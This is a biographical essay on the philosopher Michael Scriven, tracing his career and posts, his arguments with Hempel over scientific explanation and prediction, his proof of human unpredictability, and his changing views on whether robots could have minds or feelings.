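# Michael Scriven: his career from philosophy of science and mind to evaluation theory

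## Who was Michael Scriven, and where did he study and work?

Michael Scriven (1928–2023) was a philosopher who was born in Britain, grew up in Australia and worked mostly in the United States. His obituarists remember him mainly for helping to make evaluation a discipline of its own. Evaluation is the systematic determination of the merit, worth or significance of something, such as a course, programme or product. Scriven came to it from the philosophy of science, where he had worked in close contact with logical empiricism, a movement that analysed science through formal logic and observation. The émigré philosopher Herbert Feigl brought the movement to the University of Minnesota.

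### Education

Michael Scriven was born on 28 March 1928 at Beaulieu, in Hampshire in the south of England, according to *The Biographical Dictionary of Parapsychology* (Pleasants, 1964). He has an entry there because of his side interest in psychical research. The entry is the best early record of his life, and it lists his degrees and posts, with dates, up to his early thirties.

Scriven's father was a fighter pilot in the British air force and his mother was Australian, according to *Behind That Intimidating Exterior* (2024) by Jane Davidson, an evaluator from New Zealand who was Scriven's student and then his colleague and friend. During the war his mother took him and his brother to Australia, and Davidson describes several long voyages back and forth during his childhood. In an autobiographical note of 2015, printed on the bookseller AbeBooks' page *Michael Scriven*, he gave his Australian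 years as 1940 to 1950. In a late memoir, *Thoughts About an Early Evaluation Life* (2016), he traced his attitude to the value of reason partly to the constant moving and to his father's early death. The memoir also recalls a prize-winning essay from his youth on how to measure acts of valour in numbers. A reader's comment under *In Memoriam* (2023), a notice on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, places him at Geelong Grammar School, near Melbourne, in the same period as two other future philosophers, David Armstrong and Charles Hamblin.

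Scriven had wanted to fly like his father, but the war ended when he was seventeen. He studied mathematics at the University of Melbourne instead, took a first degree in 1948 and a second in 1950, and tutored in the mathematics department for the last of those years. The better evidence is that the degrees were a BA and an MA, though some encyclopedia summaries call them a BSc and an MS. Pleasants listed them as a BA and an MA within fifteen years of their award, as did Scriven in his 2015 note and his last employer, Claremont Graduate University, in its obituary, *Passings* (2023). The second was a combined honours degree in mathematics and philosophy, and Claremont describes its field as the philosophy of mathematical logic, so his move into philosophy began in Melbourne, before he went to Oxford.

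He went to Oxford in 1950. He recalled in interviews, summarised in Arizona State University's *Michael Scriven*, that he "hit his stride" there. He also rowed for the university and presided over its society for psychical research. In 1952 he left for the United States without his doctorate and began teaching in Minnesota. He received the doctorate in 1956.

### Posts

The table lists his main appointments. The dates up to 1960 come from Pleasants. Those after 1960 come mostly from later summaries of his career, and several need the comments below.

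| Years | Institution | Post | Chief work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–56 | University of Minnesota | Instructor in philosophy | Edited philosophy of science with Feigl |
| 1956–60 | Swarthmore College, Pennsylvania | Assistant professor of philosophy | Taught logic; continued the Minnesota editing |
| 1960–66 | Indiana University | Professor of the logic of science | Taught philosophy of science; first major paper on evaluation |
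| 1966–78 | University of California, Berkeley | Professor of philosophy, later of education | Textbooks on philosophy and reasoning; advice on federal evaluations |
| 1978–82 | University of San Francisco | Professor | Led the American Educational Research Association |
| 1982–89 | University of Western Australia | Professor of education | Evaluation in higher education |
| 1994–95 | Western Michigan University | Not recorded | First, short stay |
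| 1997–2002 | Claremont Graduate University, California | Professor of psychology | Taught evaluation to graduate students |
| 2003–04 | University of Auckland | Professor of evaluation | Held together with a Claremont title |
| 2004–07 | Western Michigan University | Director of the doctoral programme in evaluation | Supervised doctorates; founded a journal |
| From 2007 | Claremont Graduate University | Distinguished professor | Co-directed the Claremont Evaluation Center |

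At Minnesota, Scriven was a 24-year-old junior teacher, but he was soon co-editing the *Minnesota Studies in the Philosophy of Science* with Feigl. He published the first of his two papers on thinking machines in 1953. Swarthmore, a small liberal arts college, hired him in the year of his doctorate. A student from that first year, commenting on the notice in Leiter Reports, remembered him arriving in a Mercedes sports car and running an honours seminar on symbolic logic, "which was not really a central interest of his". The class read Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, then newly published. Scriven also took the students to meet Norwood Hanson, a philosopher of science who was also influenced by Wittgenstein. In 2015 Scriven still named Wittgenstein as one of his three main inspirations, along with the science fiction writer A. E. van Vogt and his wife, the feminist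 philosopher Mary Anne Warren.

Indiana made him a full professor at 32, in a department devoted to the history and logic of science. Another commenter on the blog counts two well-known philosophers of biology, David Hull and Larry Wright, among his students there, and sees their work as continuing his dispute with the logical empiricists' account of explanation. In *Even So, Too Soon*, a memoir of their friendship, the educational researcher Gene Glass (2024) recalls that Scriven helped to start the Social Science Education Consortium in Indiana in 1963. In 1965 a colleague showed Glass the manuscript of Scriven's "The Methodology of Evaluation". Glass then knew of Scriven only through rumours, including one that he was moving from Indiana to San Francisco. Scriven's turn to evaluation therefore began while he was still a professor of the logic of science, before his time at Berkeley.

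In his own note, Scriven lists Indiana among the places where he spent one to four years, but the dates given for his time there, 1960 to 1966, span six. Time away on fellowships might account for the difference, though nobody has documented it. Scriven and Claremont both say he spent twelve years at Berkeley. He published the textbooks *Primary Philosophy* (1966) and *Reasoning* (1976) in this period. In 1970, Glass won a large federal contract to analyse the first national survey of school aid for disadvantaged children, and Scriven was the first consultant he called.

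The University of San Francisco is the least certain entry in the table. Encyclopedia summaries include it, but Scriven left it out of his 2015 note. Claremont Graduate University's profile, *Michael Scriven*, also omits it from a long list of universities that includes North Carolina, Sydney and Stanford.

A 1983 article by Scriven gives contemporary evidence of his time at Western Australia. It appeared in *Evaluations and Reviews in Higher Education*, an issue of the newsletter of HERDSA, Australasia's society for research on higher education, and came out of his service on the university's Professorial Board. The board had voted to spend another half million dollars on the university's electron microscopy centre and to cut the library by about as much, which meant giving up some 500 journals and 10,000 requested books. The scientists were on one side of the vote and nearly everyone else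 was on the other. Scriven argued that when choosing what to fund in hard times, a university must first ask what it absolutely needs, and only then count users. The scientists at the microscope needed the library too, while most of the library's users had no need of the microscope. He then raised an objection to his own appeal to numbers, which he called the Paradox of the Toilets. Everyone on campus uses the toilets, so a head count would make them the most important thing there. He answered that a university can find substitutes for its plumbing, but access to a library is part of what makes it a university.

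His movements over the next fifteen years are less certain. According to Scriven's note, he went to New Zealand in the mid-1980s and to Western Michigan University, in Kalamazoo, in the late 1980s. Other summaries place him in Western Australia until 1989, then at the Pacific Graduate School of Psychology until 1992 and at Western Michigan in 1994–95. The note is condensed and gives only rough dates. It also lists seven years in Western Australia, which leaves little room for a move in the mid-1980s. The more specific dates are probably right, but those for his first stay in Kalamazoo lack independent support.

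Scriven's second stay in Kalamazoo is well documented. Persaud (2024), in *An Iconic Evaluation Trailblazer is Gone, but His Legacy Remains*, describes arriving there as a doctoral student in August 2004, a few days before Scriven came to take over the interdisciplinary doctorate in evaluation from Davidson, its first director. Scriven supervised Persaud's dissertation and left in 2007, days after its defence. Glass remembers a meeting that Scriven ran in Kalamazoo "around 2000, perhaps", and a visit to his lakefront house. Persaud went to a party at that house in December 2004, so the events Glass remembers very likely date from these years too.

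This is all consistent with Scriven arriving at Claremont in 1997, as both the university and Davidson report. Davidson was in the second year of a doctorate there when he joined the faculty that autumn. He came after his first period at Western Michigan, left Claremont for his second, and then returned to Claremont. His first departure from Claremont was gradual. In the winter of 2003–04, Harvard Family Research Project's *Ask the Expert* (2003) introduced him as both professor of evaluation at Auckland and professor of psychology at Claremont. These overlaps may explain why Claremont's profile credits him with fifteen years there, while his own note lists only seven.

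Scriven's Auckland title was a novelty. A few years earlier, in Harvard Family Research Project's *Interview with Michael Scriven*, he had complained that no university was creating departments of evaluation, or even chairs, and had called for graduate degrees with evaluation as the major subject. By 2004 he had held a chair in evaluation and was running a graduate degree in the subject.

His former students describe him as a demanding teacher. At Claremont, he stopped during his opening lecture to ask the class what was wrong with what he had just said, and called the one answer he got "a bit vacuous". At Western Michigan, he began with an unannounced test that did not count for marks, then told the students that their answers mostly lacked critical thinking.

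Scriven died on 28 August 2023, aged 95, in a retirement community in San Rafael, California. The American Educational Research Association's notice (AERA, 2023) and the European Evaluation Society's *Michael Scriven 1928 2023* (2023) both give this date. At least one encyclopedia summary also gives 23 August, which cannot be right because Scriven was still alive when Persaud telephoned on 26 August. He could no longer speak, but a nurse said that he could still hear.

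### Honours

Scriven led the main American associations in both of his later fields. He was president of AERA in 1978–79, and his presidential address, "Self-Referent Research", applied educational research to itself, including the journals that select and package it. His presidency of the American Evaluation Association seems to have ended around the turn of the century, since the Harvard interview calls him its immediate past president and includes a question about challenges in "this new century". He was also president of the Evaluation Network, according to Love (2024) in *Canadian Evaluation Society Tribute to Dr. Michael Scriven*.

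The American Evaluation Association gave him its Lazarsfeld award in 1986 for his contributions to evaluation theory. In 2001 he received the Jason Millman Award from a consortium for research on teacher evaluation. Before 1964, in his earlier career as a philosopher, he had won the essay competition of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* with a piece on the origin of the universe.

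He held research fellowships at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford and at Harvard, where he was an Alfred North Whitehead Fellow. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia also made him a fellow. Arizona State's profile lists all three fellowships without years. Claremont Graduate University's faculty page, which also gives no years, adds several more, including ones at the Educational Testing Service in Princeton and at a centre for theoretical psychology in Alberta.

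The University of Melbourne awarded Scriven an honorary doctorate in education on 9 September 2013, as its register, *Honorary degree holders*, shows. Claremont's obituary instead places the degree "nearly 50 years" after his Oxford doctorate, which would mean about 2005. The obituary probably took that sentence from the faculty page, which has the same wording.

### Institutions he founded or paid for

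Scriven spent a good deal of his own money publishing other people's work. He set up a small company, Edgepress, to publish *Reasoning*, and it later published the proceedings of the first international symposium on informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. *In Memoriam Michael Scriven 1928-2023* (2023), in the field's journal, credits him as one of the founders of the Association for Informal Logic and Critical Thinking in 1984. He contributed to the association's annual essay prize and later financed an anthology, *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021). Persaud learned only after Scriven's death that he had run the press from his basement and had published the first two editions of his *Evaluation Thesaurus* there.

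He founded the *Journal of MultiDisciplinary Evaluation* with Davidson in 2004 and, out of the same concern about the price of books, insisted that it be free to read online. He also insisted that it be as rigorous as the prestigious journals. After his death, its current editors, Becho and Harnar, devoted a special issue to him (*Editors’ Note*, 2024).

His last foundation was the Faster Forward Fund, to which he left his entire estate. Davidson, who helps run it, says that Scriven wanted to support unconventional ideas in evaluation that ordinary funders would not, and that he decided in his final few years to leave his estate to the discipline. The fund is older than that decision, since Scriven already listed it among his main contributions in 2015. In 2024, the estate was still unsettled, and Davidson hoped to have the fund running before the end of the year.

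## What did Scriven argue about science and human behaviour?

From 1952 to about 1966, Scriven worked mainly on what makes something an explanation and whether human behaviour is predictable even in principle. His answers supported each other. He held that people can often explain an event that nobody could have predicted, and that geology was a better model for psychology than Newton's physics. Most of the philosophers he worked among disagreed with him.

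### The Minnesota Center

Feigl founded the Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science in 1953, the year after Scriven arrived, and became its first director. According to the Center's *History*, it was almost immediately the leading institution of its kind in the world, and perhaps the only one. Feigl had belonged to the Vienna Circle, the group from which logical empiricism grew. In *Feigl & the Development of Analytic Philosophy at the University of Minnesota*, Aune (2009) recalls from his student days there that Feigl built his philosophy around two "humble questions": "What do you mean?" and "How do you know?" Feigl held that a sentence had factual meaning only if it was possible in principle to confirm or disconfirm it.

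The Center worked mainly through discussion. McMullin (2013), in *Philosophy of science breaks out*, lists its executive committee as Feigl, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and the psychologist Paul Meehl. Visitors included Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation Scriven would soon attack, and the Oxford philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Peter Strawson. Aune remembers Feigl as eager to hear people whose methods differed from his own, as Scriven's did. In a long 1958 essay on mind and body, Feigl thanked Meehl, Sellars and Scriven for their help and said that each disagreed with him on several fundamental points, for different reasons.

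Scriven was the Center's research associate. He and Feigl edited the first volume of *Minnesota Studies in the Philosophy of Science*, titled *Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis* (Feigl and Scriven, 1956). It included papers by the logician Rudolf Carnap, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and others, and two by Scriven himself. Grover Maxwell joined them as an editor of the second volume. *Definitions, explanations, and theories* (Scriven, 1958), a paper of nearly a hundred pages in that volume, was Scriven's first attack on the accepted theory of explanation.

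That theory had met little published criticism for ten years. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon says this changed in 1958, and names Scriven, Norwood Hanson and Stephen Toulmin as the most conspicuous critics influenced by Wittgenstein. The two sides disagreed partly about method. The logical empiricists defined "explanation" in an artificial formal language, with no reference to who was asking or why. Philosophers trained in England in Wittgenstein's heyday started from how people ordinarily use the word, and how good an everyday explanation is depends a lot on what the questioner already knows.

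### The covering-law model

The theory came from a 1948 paper by Hempel and his co-author Paul Oppenheim. To explain something, for Hempel and Oppenheim, in *The Logic of Explanation*, is to answer the question "why?" rather than only the question "what?" Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, his long restatement of 1965, illustrated the model with something the philosopher John Dewey had noticed while washing up. Dewey took glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, and then went back in. An explanation of this kind has five steps:

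1. Describe the event in a sentence, E: the bubbles came out and then receded.
2. State the particular facts, C₁ to Cₖ: the glasses were hot, the air around them was cooler, and soapy water on the plate formed a film across the rims.
3. State the general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, such as the law that a gas expands when heated under constant pressure.
4. Deduce E from the facts and the laws together. The deduction must fail if the laws are left out.
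5. Check that all the statements in steps 2 and 3 are true.

The hot glass warmed the cool air trapped inside, and the air expanded and pushed out the film. Then the glass cooled and the air contracted. Anyone who knew the facts and laws would have expected the bubbles, and Hempel held that this is what it means to understand why they appeared. On this view, every explanation is a potential prediction, because someone with the same information beforehand could have used the same argument to forecast the event. Hempel also allowed explanations from statistical laws, which make the event probable instead of certain.

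### Scriven's counterexamples

Scriven denied that an explanation has to contain laws. Suppose you reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the table, and a bottle of ink tips over and ruins the carpet. You know why the carpet is stained. "The certainty of this explanation is primeval," Scriven wrote in 1959, and a caveman could have been just as sure of it. But you could not state the law. At best you could say that a hard enough knock will spill an insecure bottle with enough ink in it, and you could define "hard enough" only as hard enough to spill the ink. Scriven added that discovering the laws of elasticity and inertia had not made the explanation any more certain.

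Scriven still thought laws were useful, but for justifying an explanation rather than completing it. Salmon illustrates this with a car radiator that burst because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. For Scriven, that is the whole explanation. If someone doubts it, we can justify it by citing the law that water expands when it freezes. Scriven thought that identifying causes is a skill that people learn, that some have more of than others, and that can be tested. He called its results judgments.

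Scriven argued against the link between explanation and prediction the same year in "Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory", an article in the journal *Science*. Paresis is a brain disease that only syphilis causes, but only a small share of people with syphilis develop it. When a patient does, the earlier syphilis explains it. Yet a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not get paresis. Evolutionary theory seemed to show the same pattern on a large scale. Toulmin, arguing along similar lines, pointed out that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, though many competent scientists credited it with great explanatory power.

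In other cases we learn part of the explanation only from the event itself. A man kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy. Others might have known beforehand that he was jealous, but only the killing shows that his jealousy was strong enough to make him kill. An engineer may also trace a bridge's collapse to metal fatigue by ruling out overloading and outside damage. The collapse is part of the evidence that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it.

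Scriven widened the attack in "Explanations, Predictions, and Laws" (1962), which appeared in the third Minnesota volume alongside a paper by Hempel. He pointed out that a driver in a Yugoslav garage can explain to a mechanic what is wrong with the car without using language. He argued that explanations in every field relate the puzzling thing to something the questioner already understands. He also described a wartime case in which an atom bomb is released accurately above a bridge. Whenever that happens and the bomb explodes with full force, the bridge is destroyed. But while the bomb is falling, the resistance blows up the bridge with dynamite. The law and the facts about the bomb imply that the bridge was destroyed, but the bomb did not destroy it.

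### Hempel's replies

Hempel answered that everyday explanations are usually incomplete. Some leave out laws that everyone takes for granted, as when we say that butter melted because someone put it in a hot frying pan. Others explain only part of what they claim to explain. Looser ones are "explanation sketches", outlines that further research might develop into proper arguments from laws. He did not expect scientists to write out all five steps, any more than mathematicians write out every step of a proof.

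He then pressed Scriven on what the ink explanation means. If it means more than that the table moved and then the ink spilled, it must imply that knocks of this kind generally have effects of this kind. The laws we need depend on how much we want to explain. Elementary mechanics accounts for ink running out of an overturned open bottle. No known law yields the exact shape of the stain, but the knock does not explain the shape either. The caveman might well believe that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, and he would be wrong about mercury or a specially treated fabric. This is a good reply to the claim of "primeval" certainty but a weaker one to Scriven's main point, since the caveman was right about this carpet and would have been even if his general beliefs about liquids were false.

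Hempel replied to the paresis case that a necessary condition is not usually an explanation. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but having bought one does not explain why a man won. He compared paresis with skin cancer, which strong ultraviolet radiation sometimes causes. He suggested that the full explanation of a case includes the patient's sensitivity to radiation. At present we may learn of that sensitivity only from the cancer, but a test might one day reveal it in advance, which would let us predict the illness. Hempel called explanations of this sort "self-evidencing", and treated the jealous husband and the fatigued bridge in the same way.

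The sweepstakes comparison is less conclusive than Hempel thought, because whether a ticket explains a win depends on whom we compare the winner with. The ticket explains why this man won and his brother, who had no ticket, did not, but not why he won and another ticket-holder did not. Syphilis likewise explains why one man has paresis and his healthy neighbour does not, but not why most other syphilitics escape it. Scriven was right that we often want only the first kind of explanation, though Hempel was also right that something remains to be explained. The hidden sensitivity Hempel proposed does not yet give us a law that would explain it.

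Hempel dismissed the Yugoslav garage example by saying that a theory of mathematical proof need not cover 86 proof Scotch. His argument is the stronger one here, because the models were never meant to capture every use of the word "explain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* makes this point, citing Scriven as one of those who criticised the models for failing to do so. Hempel's reply about the bombed bridge was less convincing. He objected that the bomb explanation falsely assumes a bridge was still standing when the blast arrived, but he had to strengthen Scriven's law to reach that conclusion. Scriven's wording mentions only a bomb released accurately above a bridge and exploding with full force, both of which happened.

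Hempel made a partial concession on prediction. He still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he left open whether every good prediction could serve as an explanation. Small white spots inside the cheeks reliably predict measles, but nobody thinks they explain the fever. Later philosophers largely stopped linking explanation to prediction. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), found prediction almost absent from forty years of work on explanation. She wants to bring it back as something that explanations help us do, but she does not argue for reviving Hempel's claim that the two have the same structure.

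The dispute about laws is still open. Writing of the late 1970s, Salmon described two basic ideas of explanation, an inferential one "a la Hempel" and a causal one "a la Scriven", and found powerful intuitions behind both. Hempel's idea works best where physicists derive one regularity from a deeper one, as when they derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's theory, while Scriven's suits single events such as stains and illnesses. Hempel saw that Scriven's weakness was never saying what "because" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel could not take cause as a starting point because empiricists of his school thought it circular to analyse explanation in terms of a related notion such as cause.

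### An essential unpredictability

Scriven had claimed that we sometimes explain what we could not have predicted. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) then went further and tried to prove that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows.

He began from forecasts that defeat themselves. An insurer refuses to cover a bad driver, the driver sees that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care, and has none. Psychologists had a ready answer to such cases, which was to keep the prediction secret. Scriven replied that secrecy is no help if the subject can work the prediction out. He called a person "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options. Such a person could toss a coin, and with *n* options the predictor would then have one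 chance in *n* of being right. But a person who knows enough can do better. Call the predictor P and the chooser C, and suppose that C has all of P's information and can work out what it implies before the moment of choice. The proof is short:

1. Suppose P's information implies that C will choose option A, and that this is true.
2. C has the same information, so C works out that P will predict A.
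3. C wants above all to defy the prediction, so C chooses something else.
4. The prediction is therefore false, which contradicts step 1.

So P's information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. Foreseeing the defiance and reversing the prediction does not help P, because C can work out the reversal too.

Much of the paper consists of objections and replies. One objection was that C's choice must have some cause. Scriven agreed, and said that we could find the cause afterwards. He understood determinism to mean that an event can be explained, not that anyone could have inferred it in advance. He had taken the same view of paresis, and here he applied it to every choice of this kind. Another objection was that if we really knew everything about a person, that person could not do the opposite of what we predicted. Scriven replied by proposing an experiment on himself. Someone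 guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching the prediction an all-knowing psychologist would have made, and if it matches, he has defied that prediction. The chance that no guess matches is one in four after two rounds and less than one in a thousand after ten.

Scriven also had elections and war in mind. The economist Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. Scriven answered that the pollster succeeds only by knowing things the voters do not, and that one rich contrapredictive could repeat the poll and spoil the result. His military example was a Soviet choice between bombing New York and Los Angeles. If the Americans concentrate their defences on one city, which gives them a 75 per cent chance of stopping an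 attack there, their overall chance is 37½ per cent. With three more possible targets, it falls to 15 per cent. He concluded from such cases that, in psychology, knowing a person's options is more useful than looking for exact laws. He noted that the proof also applied to computers, since it is easy to program one to be contrapredictive.

Scriven's argument did not apply to prophets, who would see the future without using any information. He had long been interested in claims of such powers. As a student he founded a society for psychical research at Melbourne University, and Pleasants lists papers by him from 1956 and 1957 on telepathy experiments, new experimental designs and theoretical possibilities in the field. Feigl, who wanted more experimental scrutiny of the findings, thought Scriven's analysis helpful because it set out which guiding principles of science the findings would contradict,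 "if they are facts". In the 1965 paper Scriven explained how an experiment could tell real precognition from unusual skill. An expert doctor's hunches may seem uncanny, but they fail if the doctor is cut off from the patient, the charts and past experience. The experimenter should therefore use random events, or events that depend on them, so that no stored information can help. A subject who could still predict them would have a supernatural power. Scriven also wanted a trial period first, to establish that the subject was reliable.

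David Lewis and Jane Richardson, then at Harvard, published the best-known reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 1966. They pointed out that P's failure is interesting only if P does the job as well as anyone could, so P must have enough time to finish calculating. C must be able to finish too, or C will never learn what to defy. But each calculation is partly about the other. P has to work out what C will do, which depends on C's reconstruction of P's reasoning, so the more calculating one of them does, the more the other may need to do. Scriven had assumed that some amount of calculation for each would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

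The proof fails without the premise that P and C can both finish their calculations. If P finishes and C does not, C has no prediction to defy, so the prediction comes true. If P does not finish, P can only guess. They argued that ordinary language makes this gap easy to miss. For any given chooser, some predictor could do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some chooser could. It is easy to conclude wrongly that both could do enough against each other. Giving C unlimited time does not help, because P can then have it too, and unless the premise is true, neither ever stops calculating.

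The reply succeeds. If determinism is true and the predictor has all the relevant facts and laws, these already imply what the chooser will do, whether or not anyone works it out. Scriven's proof assumes that the chooser can work it out in time and then do something else, which nobody could do. Lewis and Richardson therefore read the argument as a disproof of its own hidden premise. They accepted a weaker conclusion, that for any possible predictor there is some possible chooser whom that predictor cannot predict. This conclusion is strong enough for poker and war, where the players' time and information are limited anyway, so most of Scriven's practical advice about bluffing and concealment still holds.

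## What did Scriven say about thinking machines, and when?

Scriven published two papers on whether a machine could have a mind before his 1965 proof about unpredictable choosers, which applied to computers as well as people. He changed his answer between the two papers. "The Mechanical Concept of Mind" appeared in *Mind* in 1953, soon after he left Oxford for Minnesota, and argued that no robot could be conscious. "The Compleat Robot: A Prolegomena to Androidology" came out in 1960, in the proceedings of a New York meeting that took place while he was teaching at Swarthmore. It described how a robot might give us good reason to believe that it had feelings.

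### Life as a condition of consciousness

The mathematician Alan Turing had published a paper on machine intelligence in *Mind* in 1950. Adler (2008) explains in *The Challenge to the Computer* that in Turing's imitation game, an interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed asking whether a machine could do well at this game instead of whether machines can think.

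Some philosophers thought that machines could not think by definition. Mays (1952), in *Can Machines Think*, replied to Turing that we use "machine" to mean something without thought, feeling or a private inner life. A machine might repeat "I feel toothache", but the words would not have the same significance as when a person says them.

Scriven's argument of the following year rested on life instead. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, quotes its two premises, and the conclusion follows directly:

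1. Life is a necessary condition of consciousness.
2. Robots consist only of mechanical and electrical parts, so they cannot be alive.
3. Therefore no robot can be conscious.

On this argument, a robot's behaviour could never show that it was conscious, because however well it talked, it would still be made of the same parts and would still not be alive.

It is hard to find a meaning of "life" that makes both premises plausible. Biology textbooks typically describe a living thing as an organised system of cells that feeds, grows, reproduces and responds to stimuli. If cells are essential, robots are clearly not alive, but then someone has to explain why consciousness needs cells. If the essential features are feeding, growing and reproducing, the link with consciousness is easier to believe, but a machine might one day do these things too.

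The philosopher Paul Ziff defended a similar view in "The Feelings of Robots", a January 1959 article that cites Scriven's paper. "Only living creatures can literally have feelings," Ziff wrote. His point was about language. He argued that saying a robot feels tired is a contradiction, because "robot" refers to something lifeless and "feels tired" applies only to living things. He likewise held that robots may calculate but cannot literally reason, and may voice apologies but cannot make them. Ziff added that a robot's maker decides how it behaves, and could build it to act tired after lifting a feather.

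Long defends Ziff's position on better grounds than word meanings. He argues that people and animals have needs that come from being alive, and that we understand their behaviour by reference to those needs. A robot that cries out when burned has no such needs, only its designers' purposes. Jay Rosenberg, a colleague whom Long was answering, agreed that interests matter. He held that ELIZA, an early program that imitated a therapist, was not intelligent because it could not care about anything. But he thought that a later machine might have interests of its own, and Long's point rules this out only if organisms alone can have needs. Long also considers whether people who lived among convincing androids would stretch the concept of mind to include them. He prefers to say that we would be using "pain" of a robot in a secondary sense, as children do of a doll. Either way, Ziff's rule of language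 describes how people talk about robots now, which is weak evidence about what a robot could feel.

### The truthful robot

When Ziff's article appeared, Scriven was about to abandon the view they shared. His paper "The Compleat Robot" was published in *Dimensions of Mind* (Hook, 1960), the proceedings of the third annual New York University Institute of Philosophy, held on 15 and 16 May 1959. Scriven now held that a robot's behaviour, as evidence of a mind, "is not decisive (contra Turing), neither is it negligible". He still disagreed with Turing, but he no longer thought that a robot's construction settles in advance whether it has a mind.

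According to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, Scriven called Turing's game "oversimple" as a test of whether a robot had feelings. The rules of the game make the problem easy to see. The hidden players need not tell the truth and may say anything that helps them avoid detection. A machine that claims to be sad may only be trying to win. Scriven's alternative was to rule out lying:

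1. Build a robot that cannot utter a falsehood.
2. Teach it English, and feed great literature into its memory, so that it has people's descriptions of feelings to go by.
3. Ask it whether it has feelings, or whether it is a person.
4. Accept the answer. The first robot to say "Yes", Scriven wrote, "will qualify".

Scriven expected the objection that the robot would not understand the question, and replied that we would have every good reason to think it did, "as we have for thinking this of other people". This is a fair answer about understanding, since we judge whether people understand a word mainly by how they use it. It is less convincing about feelings, because other people resemble us in more than their use of words. John Stuart Mill, whom Long quotes, reasoned that feelings came between stimulus and behaviour in himself, and so probably did in other living people, who were like him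 in all other respects. That comparison gives much less reason to think that a robot built from different parts has feelings.

Scriven made his change of mind explicit when editors reprinted the 1953 paper. In an addendum dated 1963, published in the collection *Minds and Machines* (1964), he withdraws the old conclusion and refers readers to "The Compleat Robot". Another collection, *The Modeling of Mind* (1963), prints the paper with a postscript, which Adler cites alongside other works that endorse Turing's prediction of a machine able to hold a conversation. Adler also lists the 1953 paper itself among "extravagant claims" for machines, although it argues that no robot can be conscious. He probably read the paper together with its postscript.

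Scriven foresaw that robots with feelings would raise moral questions and inspire "novel moral causes", including Societies for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. In the same volume, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, but he was concerned with whether they would obey and did not suppose that anyone would feel responsible for their welfare. Harris counts both passages among the early academic remarks on what people might owe to machines. Few publications discussed the subject at any length before the twenty-first century, and Harris finds that people who wrote about it often seemed unaware of one another.

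### Proteins and transistors

The physicist Satosi Watanabe replied to Scriven in the same volume. Watanabe allowed that a protein machine might be conscious, though he would call it a man-made animal. He held that a machine of vacuum tubes, diodes and transistors could not be expected to be conscious, but his only argument was that this was obvious to "well-disciplined common sense". His position is close to the one Scriven published in 1953. Scriven had probably heard the point about proteins before, since Adler mentions a comment by Feigl about the lack of proteins in Scriven's "androids" and cites the Minnesota volume of 1958 for it.

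Hilary Putnam, another contributor to the volume, later gave the fullest answer to such objections. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) argued that physically different systems can have the same psychology, meaning that the same laws connect their beliefs, wants and sensations with one another and with what they do. Putnam imagined a community of robots who know as little about their own insides as the ancient Greeks knew about the nervous system. These robots do philosophy and eventually build robots of their own. One of their philosophers then argues that the new machines merely go into certain physical states, while real persons, meaning the first robots, have sensations. The robot philosopher has the same grounds as Watanabe, so anyone who accepts Watanabe's argument but rejects the robot's needs a better reason than the difference in materials.

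Putnam also answered the argument from programming, which Ziff had used. He argued that a robot could start out as helpless as a baby and learn our culture by growing up among people. If it then invented a joke, the wit would not be the programmer's, because the programmer had built only a system that could one day make jokes. Putnam added that if we discovered that we were artefacts, and that our makers had anticipated everything we say, we would hardly conclude that we had never been conscious.

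But Putnam did not think this proved that robots were conscious. He thought the usual arguments against robot consciousness were bad, and that there were almost no arguments for it. He called the question the problem of the "civil rights of robots" because he thought it might become a political issue sooner than people expected.

### What the robot would have to know

Scriven's test requires a robot that cannot say anything false. Honesty is not enough, because a robot that says what it believes could still be mistaken about itself. Its builders can guarantee true answers only where they can connect the answers to the facts. They could attach a meter to its battery and have it report the charge. To do the same for feelings, they would already have to know which of its internal states, if any, were feelings, and this is what they hoped to learn by asking the robot.

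Putnam gives an example of the kind of connection the test needs. When one of his robots sees something red, a switch called flip-flop 72 goes on, and the robot can then correctly say that something looks red, even if it has never heard of flip-flops. Because the switch's state helps produce the report, the report is evidence about that state. Whether being in that state amounts to having a sensation is a further question, which is why Putnam kept the robot's "sensation" in quotation marks. Watanabe and Scriven could therefore still disagree even if a machine truthfully answered "Yes."

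Perez and Robert Long (not the Douglas Long who defended Ziff) try to get round the builders' problem in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). They suggest training language models to answer many questions about themselves whose answers the trainers can check. They hope that a model trained this way will learn to examine its own states, and will then be able to do so when asked about pain or desire. They did not count what the models of 2023 said about themselves as evidence, partly because those models had learned to imitate human writing, so they want to control for what a model has read about consciousness. Scriven's second step creates the same problem, since a robot with a memory full of great literature might say that it has feelings because the people in the books say they do. Perez and Long's list of earlier tests based on what a machine says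 includes Turing's but not Scriven's.

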